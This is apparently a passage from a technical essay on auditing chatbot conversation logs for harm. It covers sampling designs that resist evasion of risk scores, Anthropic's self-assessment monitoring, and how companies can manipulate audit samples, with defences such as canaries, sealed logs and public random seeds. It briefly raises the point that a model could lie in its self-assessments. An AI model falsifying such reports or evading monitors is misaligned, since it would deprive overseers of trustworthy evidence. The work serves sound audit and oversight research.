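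Uniform sampling is an expensive defence if the judge still works, since its standard error is then about three times that of the square-root rule. An auditor can limit the damage from evasion and still use the score by making a share a of the draws uniformly and the rest according to the score. If the score alone would select record i with probability sᵢ, the mixed probability is

qᵢ = a/N + (1 − a) × sᵢ.

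The selection probability qᵢ is never less than a/N, so no record's weight can be more than 1/a times its weight under uniform sampling, and Σ yᵢ/qᵢ is at most NT/a. When harm is rare enough for T² to be negligible, the variance is therefore at most 1/a times that of uniform sampling, whatever risk scores the harmful conversations received. The auditor must divide each label by the full qᵢ, whichever kind of draw selected the record.

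In the running example, suppose the targeted draws are uniform over the 1,000 flagged conversations. The table gives the standard errors for 10,000 draws with replacement.

| Share of uniform draws | Judge works as before | All harms unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 3,160 |
| 50% | 447 | 1,414 |
| 90% | 335 | 1,054 |
| 97% | 326 | 1,015 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The half-and-half design limits the variance to twice that of uniform sampling, but here a 97% uniform share is better in both cases. With 1,000 flagged conversations, 5,000 targeted draws would select each one about five times. The 97% design is nearly the same as the square-root rule. Reading every flagged conversation once and sampling the rest is close to a 90% uniform mixture.

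A half-and-half design makes more sense when the judge flags many conversations but misses few harmful ones. Suppose it flags 100,000 conversations, including 999 of the 1,000 harmful ones. The square-root rule then gives only 24% of the draws to unflagged conversations. Its standard error is about 131 if the judge works, but about 2,030 if evasion leaves all the harmful conversations unflagged. Making half the draws uniform and half from the flagged conversations raises the first figure slightly, to 147, and lowers the second to 1,414.

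Equal shares also have theoretical support when the auditor does not know which of several designs is best. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (He and Owen, 2014) explains that a correction based on the sampling distributions can limit the mixture's variance relative to that of the best design in it. Equal shares minimise the worst-case ratio of these two variances, but they are wasteful when there are many designs. The paper also shows how to improve the shares using a preliminary sample. This is risky for an auditor who expects evasion, because a preliminary sample with no missed harms would shift the shares towards the targeted draws.

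Learning the targeted probabilities from data adds another source of error. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) studies a mixture in which a fixed distribution has share δ and a learned one has the rest. Its error bound has one term that multiplies a measure of the learning error by 1/δ, which shrinks as δ grows, and another term, δ/(1 − δ), which grows with δ. A larger fixed share therefore helps more when the learned distribution is unreliable.

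### Choosing the mixture from the data

The robust method of Li and colleagues moves the sampling probabilities towards uniform when a model's confidence is unreliable, and determines how far to move them. Their preferred version raises each score-based inclusion probability πᵢ to the power 1 − ρ and rescales the results to fit the label budget. The design follows the score when ρ is 0 and is uniform when ρ is 1.

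If the score is a calibrated probability that the judge's flag is wrong, setting ρ to 1/2 gives the square-root rule. This may partly explain why the method can beat both plain active sampling and uniform sampling.

To choose ρ, Li and colleagues first label some records and use them to estimate êᵢ², the expected squared error of the prediction for each record. They could then minimise Σ êᵢ²/πᵢ over the possible designs, but the error estimates may themselves be wrong. They therefore allow the list of squared errors to differ from the estimates by a vector of length at most c, and choose the ρ with the smallest worst-case sum. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that worst case is

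Σ êᵢ²/πᵢ + c × √(Σ 1/πᵢ²).

The second term penalises very large weights, so a larger c makes sampling more uniform. The researchers choose c by cross-validation, testing different values on held-out labels.

The tests used a Pew survey about approval of Joe Biden's political messaging and census data about age and income, with 500 trials for each setting. With few early labels, plain active sampling had much higher variance than uniform sampling on the Pew data. The robust method was never worse than either. As the number of early labels grew, the chosen ρ fell and the design relied more on the estimated errors. The intervals also reached the intended 90% coverage.

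Nobody in these datasets was trying to fool the score. In the running example, 1,000 uniform early labels would have only about a 1% chance of including a missed harm, so they would be almost no help in finding where the judge fails. Labels collected before a new jailbreak appeared could also make the score look reliable after it had stopped working. Li and colleagues prove that their method is at least as precise as both alternatives in large samples, but only if the estimate of ρ approaches its best value. They also acknowledge that a poor choice of the allowed error can make the design too uniform or not uniform enough.

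The robust method also combines the designs in a way that protects less against very low scores than a simple mixture does. At ρ = 1/2, a conversation with a score of 1 in a billion is only a hundredth as likely to be included as one with a score of 1 in 100,000. A mixture with half its draws uniform would give both conversations at least half the inclusion probability they would have under uniform sampling. An auditor worried about evasion could fix that uniform share in advance and use the robust method only for the remaining draws.

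### Scores written by the audited model

A company can also have the chatbot score its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this. After each of Claude's replies, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude then states whether there was a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation.

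Zhang and colleagues compared self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 with a stronger classifier. With false positives held to 1%, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that the classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of those with a high priority for review. The assessment takes little extra computation because the conversation is still in the model's working memory. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news article about the method, it adds less than 2% to the computation needed to run the model.

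The published 78% figure measures agreement with another classifier, so harms that both miss do not affect it. Suppose that classifier catches 900 of 1,000 harmful conversations and self-assessment catches 78% of those, or 702. Self-assessment might catch between none and all of the other 100, so its true recall could be from 70% to 80%. If the classifier catches only 500, the range is 39% to 89%.

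The two may well miss some of the same things. Anthropic trained self-assessment on examples from a stronger model, and 凤凰网 notes that it can inherit that model's blind spots. But when Anthropic left cyberattacks or financial fraud out of the training examples, self-assessment still caught nearly as many of them. It has also found large-scale misuse that other methods missed, including more than 100,000 serious child-abuse violations from one API customer. These results show that self-assessment can recognise more than it was trained on, but they are little evidence of how well it would recognise kinds of harm that nobody has identified.

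Other monitors that depend on a model's own understanding have a related weakness. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tested monitors that detect harmful prompts from the internal activations of 15 models. At the same false-alarm rate, the monitors caught fewer reworded harmful prompts than the models' own refusals did. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. If an auditor uses such a monitor to decide what to sample, much of the sample may be conversations in which the model refused and did no harm. Self-assessment records refusals separately, so an auditor could sample refused requests with a lower but nonzero probability, in case some of the refusals were only partial.

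Even an honest self-assessment cannot replace human labels. If self-assessment flagged 780 of the running example's 1,000 harmful conversations and 1% of the harmless ones, it would produce about 100,800 flags. An auditor who counted every flag as a harmful output would report about 100 times the true number. Using the flags as predictions in a difference estimator would raise the standard error of a uniform sample from 1,000 to about 10,000, because more than 99% of the flags would be false alarms. Multiplying the flags by the best λ would prevent this increase, but the standard error would still be close to 1,000.

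The same self-assessment flags make a good risk score for choosing what to read, even though they would make very poor reference labels. Under the square-root rule, 10,000 draws would give a standard error of about 555, compared with 1,000 for a uniform sample. If all 1,000 harms later became unflagged, the standard error would rise to about 1,085, only slightly higher than for the uniform sample.

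凤凰网 points out that a model able to deceive people in its replies could also lie in its self-assessments. This matters more if the auditor uses the self-assessments as labels, because the estimate then omits any harm that the model falsely reports as safe. If the auditor uses them only for sampling, a false report of safety makes a harmful conversation less likely to be sampled, but human labels still correct for this on average.

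A company's flag counts are also hard to compare across models, because each model writes its own assessments. 凤凰网 reports that in Anthropic's tests of four model sizes, recall rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest at the same false-positive rate. Given the same 1,000 harmful requests, the smallest model would correctly flag about 160 and the largest about 960, so the largest would appear to receive six times as much misuse.

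How the company uses the score affects how quickly users learn to evade it. According to 凤凰网, when Anthropic tried blocking conversations immediately based on self-assessment, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because they could see what triggered a block and try again. Anthropic instead runs the self-assessment in the background and groups flags by organisation each night. This gives attackers less information, though they can still learn from account closures.

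### Harm that reviewers do not recognise

No sampling design can correct for harms that no reviewer would recognise. If reviewers would recognise only 600 of the 1,000 harmful conversations and flagged no harmless ones, reviewing the entire log would still give a total of 600, with a standard error of zero.

Reviewers may miss a harm because it isn't evident from the transcript alone. A chatbot's false claim to have completed a task can look ordinary until somebody checks the files, and a dangerous error in medical advice may be obvious only to a specialist. More time, expert reviewers and evidence from outside the transcript can help. Agreement between the judge, the self-assessment and the reviewers is weak evidence that an output is harmless, because all three may miss the same harm.

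An auditor can test reviewers by adding conversations with known harms to their workload without telling them which ones. If they recognise 45 of 50, their estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 78% to 97%. But the auditor can only add harms that somebody has already recognised, so the test cannot measure recall for kinds of harm that nobody yet knows how to recognise.

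## When the audited company supplies the sample

The earlier sections assumed that the auditor draws the sample. In practice, the company usually controls the log, the computer that makes the draw and the files that reviewers read, and it could lose customers or be fined if the estimate is high. Every estimator in those sections requires that whether a record is harmful affects its selection only through the known probabilities, and that selecting a record does not change what it contains.

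Let πᵢ be the inclusion probability that the company reports for record i, and aᵢ the record's actual chance of selection. Let gᵢ be the chance that the record is harmful in the form that reviewers see, given that the draw selected it. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate then has the expected value

sum of (aᵢ/πᵢ) × gᵢ over all N records.

If the company draws the sample honestly, aᵢ equals πᵢ and gᵢ equals yᵢ, so the sum is T. A dishonest company can bias the estimate by lowering either aᵢ or gᵢ, and the confidence interval does not reflect this bias.

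### How the draw can fail

A company that chooses the records can leave out the harmful ones. Suppose the auditor asks for a uniform sample of 10,000 conversations from the running example, and the company replaces every harmful one with a harmless one. The auditor sees no harmful conversations, which also happens in 37% of honest samples. If the auditor instead asks for every flagged conversation and a random 9,000 of the others, the company can replace any harmful ones among the 9,000. The auditor then sees no harmful conversations among the 9,000, which also happens in 91% of honest samples.

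The company can draw random samples until it gets one it likes, without removing anything from the logs. If it can recognise the harmful conversations, it needs about 2.7 attempts on average to get a uniform sample of 10,000 that contains none. For a sample of 100,000 it needs about 23,000 attempts, which is still easy for a computer. The auditor would find nothing wrong with the program or its settings, because a random number generator did select the final sample.

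The draw can also fail if the company learns which conversations will be sampled before the log is fixed. Suppose selection depends on a hash of each conversation's identifier, and the company knows the formula. It can then tell at the start of a conversation whether reviewers will read it, and use a safer model or a stricter filter if they will. Only 1 conversation in 1,000 would need this treatment. The auditor would see genuine records with correct inclusion probabilities, but those records would show how the company treats conversations it expects reviewers to read.

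Something similar has happened with advertisements. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators used to search its ad library for scams. Meta repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scam ads it found, so what the regulators found made the platform look cleaner than it was.

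Finally, the company can alter records after they are selected. A uniform sample of 10,000 contains one harmful conversation on average, so an employee may need to rewrite only one reply. An auditor who receives only the altered version sees an ordinary harmless conversation. If the company instead reports the record missing, the auditor can assume the worst and count it as harmful, as election auditors do with missing ballots.

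### Samples built to pass a test of randomness

An auditor who knows something about every record can check whether the sample resembles the whole log. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) tests how well such checks work when the company knows about them. In the paper's scenario, a model favours one group over another, and the auditor wants to know how much a sensitive feature such as race contributes to the gap. The auditor has the model's output for everyone in the dataset, but receives full details only for a subset of each group. The company chooses one of these subsets to make the sensitive feature seem unimportant, while keeping the subset's distribution of outputs close to that of the whole group.

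The auditor uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to measure the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the company's subset and a random subset, and the Wald test to compare the average output of the company's subset with that of the whole group. With honest subsets, the tests raised a false alarm 3.8% to 5.0% of the time, as intended. Laberge and colleagues then made 46 attacks on four datasets, using subsets of 200 people. The feature's apparent importance fell by a median of about 90% on two datasets and about 50% on the others, and the tests consistently failed to detect the fraud.

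The attack was designed to evade the auditor's tests. For each possible selection scheme, the company ran those tests on 100 trial subsets and rejected the scheme if they detected manipulation in too many of the subsets (more than 10% in the published example). The same tests consistently detected a cruder attack that altered the data with a genetic algorithm. Tests of randomness can therefore expose a careless company, but they are weak against one that can run them before choosing its sample.

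The experiments were about explanations of a model's decisions, but the attack requires only control over which records the auditor gets, so it also applies to logs. The attack is also much easier when harm is rare. In the running example, the company could replace an unflagged harmful conversation with an unflagged harmless one of the same length, language and date. Any test on those features and the flags would give the same result as on the original sample, so it would detect the swap no more often than it raises false alarms.

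### Answers prepared for the auditor

Most research on manipulated audits concerns auditors who send queries to a model. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, assume that the company answers honestly during the audit but later switches to another model that gives the same answers to the audited queries. An auditor who knows what type of model the company uses might choose queries that leave the company little room to change the model's other answers. But if that type of model can fit any set of answers, as large models nearly can, no method of choosing queries protects better than random sampling.

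A later switch cannot change last month's log, so this result is mainly a reason not to use an old audit to judge today's model. But the same reasoning applies to logs. If a model can fit any set of answers, we can't infer its other answers from one of them. Likewise, one harmless conversation doesn't rule out harm in the next. The 10,000 conversations that people read are evidence about the 10 million in the log only because they were drawn at random.

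*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies a company that gives the auditor different answers from those it gives its users. The auditor has a reference set of cases with known correct answers, and suspects manipulation if the company gets too many of them wrong. The paper proves that this check gives no protection if the company knows the reference set, because it can then choose answers that look both fair and accurate.

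They also tested private reference sets on census data about employment and on photographs of celebrities. The simulated companies could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. When the model's task was to recognise smiles, the amount they could hide fell to zero as the number of queries approached 5,000, but in the other three settings shown, they could still hide some unfairness.

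For a log, the auditor can use their own conversations with the chatbot as the reference set, provided they hold them through ordinary accounts that the company doesn't know are theirs. The check can be stricter than in the experiments, where a model sometimes misclassifies a photograph even if nobody has cheated. A log that nobody has tampered with should reproduce the auditor's conversations word for word.

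### Why one source is not enough

Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, prove that an auditor whose only source is under the company's control cannot detect manipulated answers that meet the required threshold. The company knows the queries and what the auditor is measuring, so if its honest answers would fail, it can send others that pass. Passing answers must exist, because otherwise every company would fail and the audit would be useless. The auditor therefore receives answers that a compliant company could have sent.

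The same proof applies to logs. Suppose a company has promised to keep harm below 2 in 10,000 conversations, but 3,000 of its 10 million are harmful. It rewrites 2,000 of them to look harmless. Another company could honestly have produced the resulting log, so an auditor can't prove the fraud from the log alone. Labeling more conversations from the altered log would only make the estimate of its false rate, 1 in 10,000, more precise.

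Their remedy is to compare the company's data with a second source that it does not control, such as what users see on their screens. Two sources can disagree for innocent reasons, so the auditor needs to know the share p of records that match when the company is honest. If the company alters a share γ of the records, the expected share of mismatches rises from 1 − p to

γ × p + (1 − γ) × (1 − p).

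In a simulation with census income data, p was 94.2%. To appear fair, the company had to change about 32% of its negative predictions for women. The paper reports that 127 cross-checks, out of a budget of 750 queries, would detect this 70% of the time. The 70% seems too low for the stated values. By the formula, the changes raise the expected number of mismatches from about 7 to 43, which should make detection almost certain.

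A match rate of 94.2% would not help the auditor detect tampering when the harm is rare, because altering 1 reply in 10,000 would raise the mismatch rate only from 5.80% to about 5.81%. The auditor needs copies that should match exactly, so that a single unexplained difference is evidence of tampering.

The auditor also has to measure p independently. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that the check fails if the company supplies p, because the company can claim enough innocent mismatches to explain away its changes. A chatbot company might blame differences on formatting or on replies that the user regenerated. The auditor could test that claim with its own accounts.

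### Hiding the sample from the company

The 2026 proposal by Godinot and colleagues prevents the company from learning which answers the auditor checks. The auditor and the company first agree on N candidate queries. The company answers all of them and commits to the answers by sending a digest, a short code that would not match a different set of answers. The auditor then draws n queries at random and fetches their answers by private information retrieval. The auditor encrypts the request, the company's computer applies it to the whole table of answers, and only the auditor can decrypt the result.

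The auditor also includes k canaries, which are queries whose true answers it already knows from another source. In an ordinary audit, where the company can see the n queries, the probability of detecting manipulation is

1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k.

Here m is the number of answers the company altered, and q is the probability that it cannot tell a canary from the other queries. If the company recognizes a canary, it leaves the answer alone. Otherwise, it alters the answer with probability m/n. Each canary therefore exposes the company with probability qm/n, and the company escapes detection by all k canaries with probability (1 − qm/n)^k. When the sample is hidden, the company has to alter answers throughout the candidate set, so N replaces n.

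Suppose the company recognises no canaries, so q is 1, and alters 50 of 10,000 answers. With 100 canaries, the probability of detection is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. The table gives other cases.

| Answers altered, out of 10,000 | 100 canaries | 500 canaries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 39% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

If the company recognised a fifth of the canaries, the two probabilities for 50 altered answers would fall to 33% and 87%.

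Hiding the sample forces the company to alter more answers, but it also spreads the altered answers over a larger set. In tests on credit, criminal-justice and hate-speech data, where the candidate set was twice the size of the sample, hiding the sample roughly doubled detection probabilities. For racial differences in the criminal-justice data, 50 canaries gave a 68% chance of detection with a visible sample and 90% with a hidden one. Judging by the published counts, this is probably because the company had to hide only half of its unfairness to pass with a visible sample, but hid all of it when the sample was hidden, in case the random sample looked worse than the candidate set. In the hate-speech data, where the gap was small and one group made up only 8% of the candidates, the chance of detection was still under 3%.

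The company might alter the one harmful conversation in a visible sample of 10,000, or all 1,000 harmful conversations in the full log of 10 million. Either way, it alters 1 conversation in 10,000, so 500 random checks have only about a 5% chance of detecting an alteration. Hiding the sample still helps. If the company can see the sample, its staff can read all 10,000 conversations and alter every harmful one. Otherwise, it can only alter the harmful conversations it finds in the full log, so the 100 that its judge missed would probably remain unchanged.

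The auditor can also make canaries much more effective by using harmful conversations. Suppose the company altered 900 of the 1,000 harmful conversations, and the auditor had copies of two, chosen at random from the 1,000. There is a 99% chance that at least one copy would not match the company's version. Even if the company altered only 500, five copies would give a 97% chance of finding a mismatch.

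Private retrieval took about 28 milliseconds per query from a 128-mebibyte table and 3.6 seconds from an 8-gibibyte one. Fetching 10,000 records one at a time from the larger table would take about 10 hours and transfer about 24 gibibytes, three times the size of the table. Full conversations would take up far more space than the yes/no answers in the tests. An auditor may not need private retrieval for a single audit of a log, since a company that has already committed to the log gains little from learning which records were sampled. Private retrieval would be more useful for repeated audits, where earlier samples could reveal what the auditor tends to look for.

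### Sealing the log

In a practical procedure, the company first commits to the log, before anyone can know which conversations will be sampled. It computes a hash of each conversation, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. It then combines the fingerprints in pairs repeatedly until one remains, and publishes that one or gives it to the regulator. If the log holds 10 million conversations, the company can later prove that a conversation belongs to it by supplying only about 24 fingerprints.

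The seal should also cover the identifiers, the risk scores and the number of records. Otherwise the company could lower the scores of harmful conversations after learning which random numbers they received.

The computation probably takes only a few minutes for 10 million conversations. But a seal protects only what is in the log at the time of sealing, so the company can still rewrite or omit conversations before then. Sealing the log every hour instead of every month leaves less time for this, but it does not show that the log is complete.

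Sealing also creates a privacy risk, because someone could guess a short conversation and check whether its fingerprint appears in the log. To prevent this, the company should add a secret random number to each conversation before hashing it. If a user later deletes the conversation, the company can delete the text and the random number and keep only the fingerprint. An auditor who draws that record can then tell that a conversation is missing but cannot read it.

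### Drawing the seed in public

The next step is to choose a random seed, the number a computer uses to generate the whole sample. Election auditors already do this in public. In Colorado, which began statewide risk-limiting audits in 2017, counties first submit their lists of ballots and the machines' reading of each one. People then roll ten-sided dice at a public meeting to produce a 20-digit seed. A published program uses the seed to select the ballots to examine, and anyone with the program and the ballot lists can check the selection.

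The order matters because officials who knew the seed before finalizing the lists could adjust them to keep a ballot out of the sample. A chatbot company could do the same by changing the identifiers in its logs. A public draw also prevents the company from trying thousands of seeds and keeping the one that favors it most, as long as it cannot demand another draw when it dislikes the result.

The dice cost almost nothing, but reviewers have to wait for the roll before they start reading. With ordinary Poisson sampling, they can start as soon as a conversation arrives. Sealing the logs and generating a new seed each day would keep the delay to about a day. The auditor must also draw the sample before the company deletes old conversations under its privacy rules.

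### Recomputing the inclusion probabilities

The auditor then repeats the selection instead of trusting the company's weights. To do this, it needs the sealed list of identifiers and scores, the agreed sampling rule and the seed. It calculates each inclusion probability πᵢ and repeats the Poisson draw, generating each record's random number from the seed and the identifier. At 20 bytes per record, the list for 10 million conversations would be about 200 megabytes.

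This step lets the auditor detect when a company has sampled from only part of the log. Suppose the company took the 9,000 unflagged conversations from the half of the log it considered safest and reported the usual weight of 1,111 for each. The weights would look right, but nearly all the identifiers would differ from those the auditor had calculated.

The scores can be misleading even when the calculation is correct, so the sampling rule needs a minimum inclusion probability, as it does when users evade the score.

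The auditor doesn't need names or conversation text to recompute the draw. Random identifiers are better than account numbers, since a list of accounts and times could reveal when particular people used the chatbot.

### Matching records against other copies

The last step is to compare some sealed records with copies that the company does not control. Users can supply exports of their own conversations, and the auditor can supply conversations from its test accounts. The chatbot could digitally sign each reply to prevent forged copies from casting suspicion on an honest company. A signed reply that was missing from the sealed log would then be strong evidence against the company.

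Recruiting users takes time, and volunteers, like people who complain, are not a random sample. Even if 300 randomly chosen conversations all matched, the rule of three would only give an upper bound of 1% on the share of the log that the company had altered, which is 100 times the harmful-output rate in the running example. That bound assumes random sampling, so it would not be justified for volunteers.

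The auditor can use test accounts to collect copies of harmful conversations, and a few can be enough. The company may recognise the testers, so Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest changing internet addresses and imitating ordinary users' behaviour. The auditor also has to leave these conversations out of the estimate, because ordinary users did not produce them.

Matching can protect volunteers' privacy if they first submit only a fingerprint and share the text only when it fails to match. The people in the random sample have not volunteered, and reviewers have to read their conversations. A sample of 10,000 conversations exposes far fewer people than the 20 million in the copyright dispute, but it still intrudes on their privacy. The company could hide names and contact details if it had sealed them separately from the rest of the text. Reviewers could also work on a secure computer that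 prevents copying.

### The EU's rules for platform audits

EU law already gives auditors of the largest online platforms and search engines some of this control. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) supplements the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires these services to have an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor may sample data and should aim for a representative sample. The audit report should justify the sample's size and the sampling method. The auditor should also minimise the risk that the sample leads to a different conclusion from the one the full data would support.

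The regulation leaves the choice of sample to the auditor. Its introductory text says the company should not influence the auditor's methods, tests or collection of evidence, and Article 5 requires the company to give access to all necessary data, including personal data. But the company selects the auditor, signs the contract and runs the systems that hold the data. These provisions do not mention a sealed log or a public seed, so an auditor could follow them and still receive an altered log.

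Under the regulation, auditors are to be sceptical of evidence and consider other sources of information where appropriate. Possible methods include data scraping and adversarial tests. For chat functions based on large language models, an auditor might examine digital records and logs. For personalised systems, the regulation suggests sampling from different groups of users or justifying the margin of error. For a rare harm, that margin should come from an exact bound.

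These rules now cover ChatGPT. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, ChatGPT became a very large online search engine under the DSA on August 31, 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional obligations. Under the delegated regulation's timetable, the first audit report would be due by about January 2028.

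ChatGPT's designation under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) may cover only part of the log. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the audits and other duties will apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, only part of the total. An auditor might therefore be entitled to sample conversations that used search but not the others. The EU's AI Act separately requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, but a general chatbot usually falls outside that category, and the requirement does not specify how an auditor should draw a sample.
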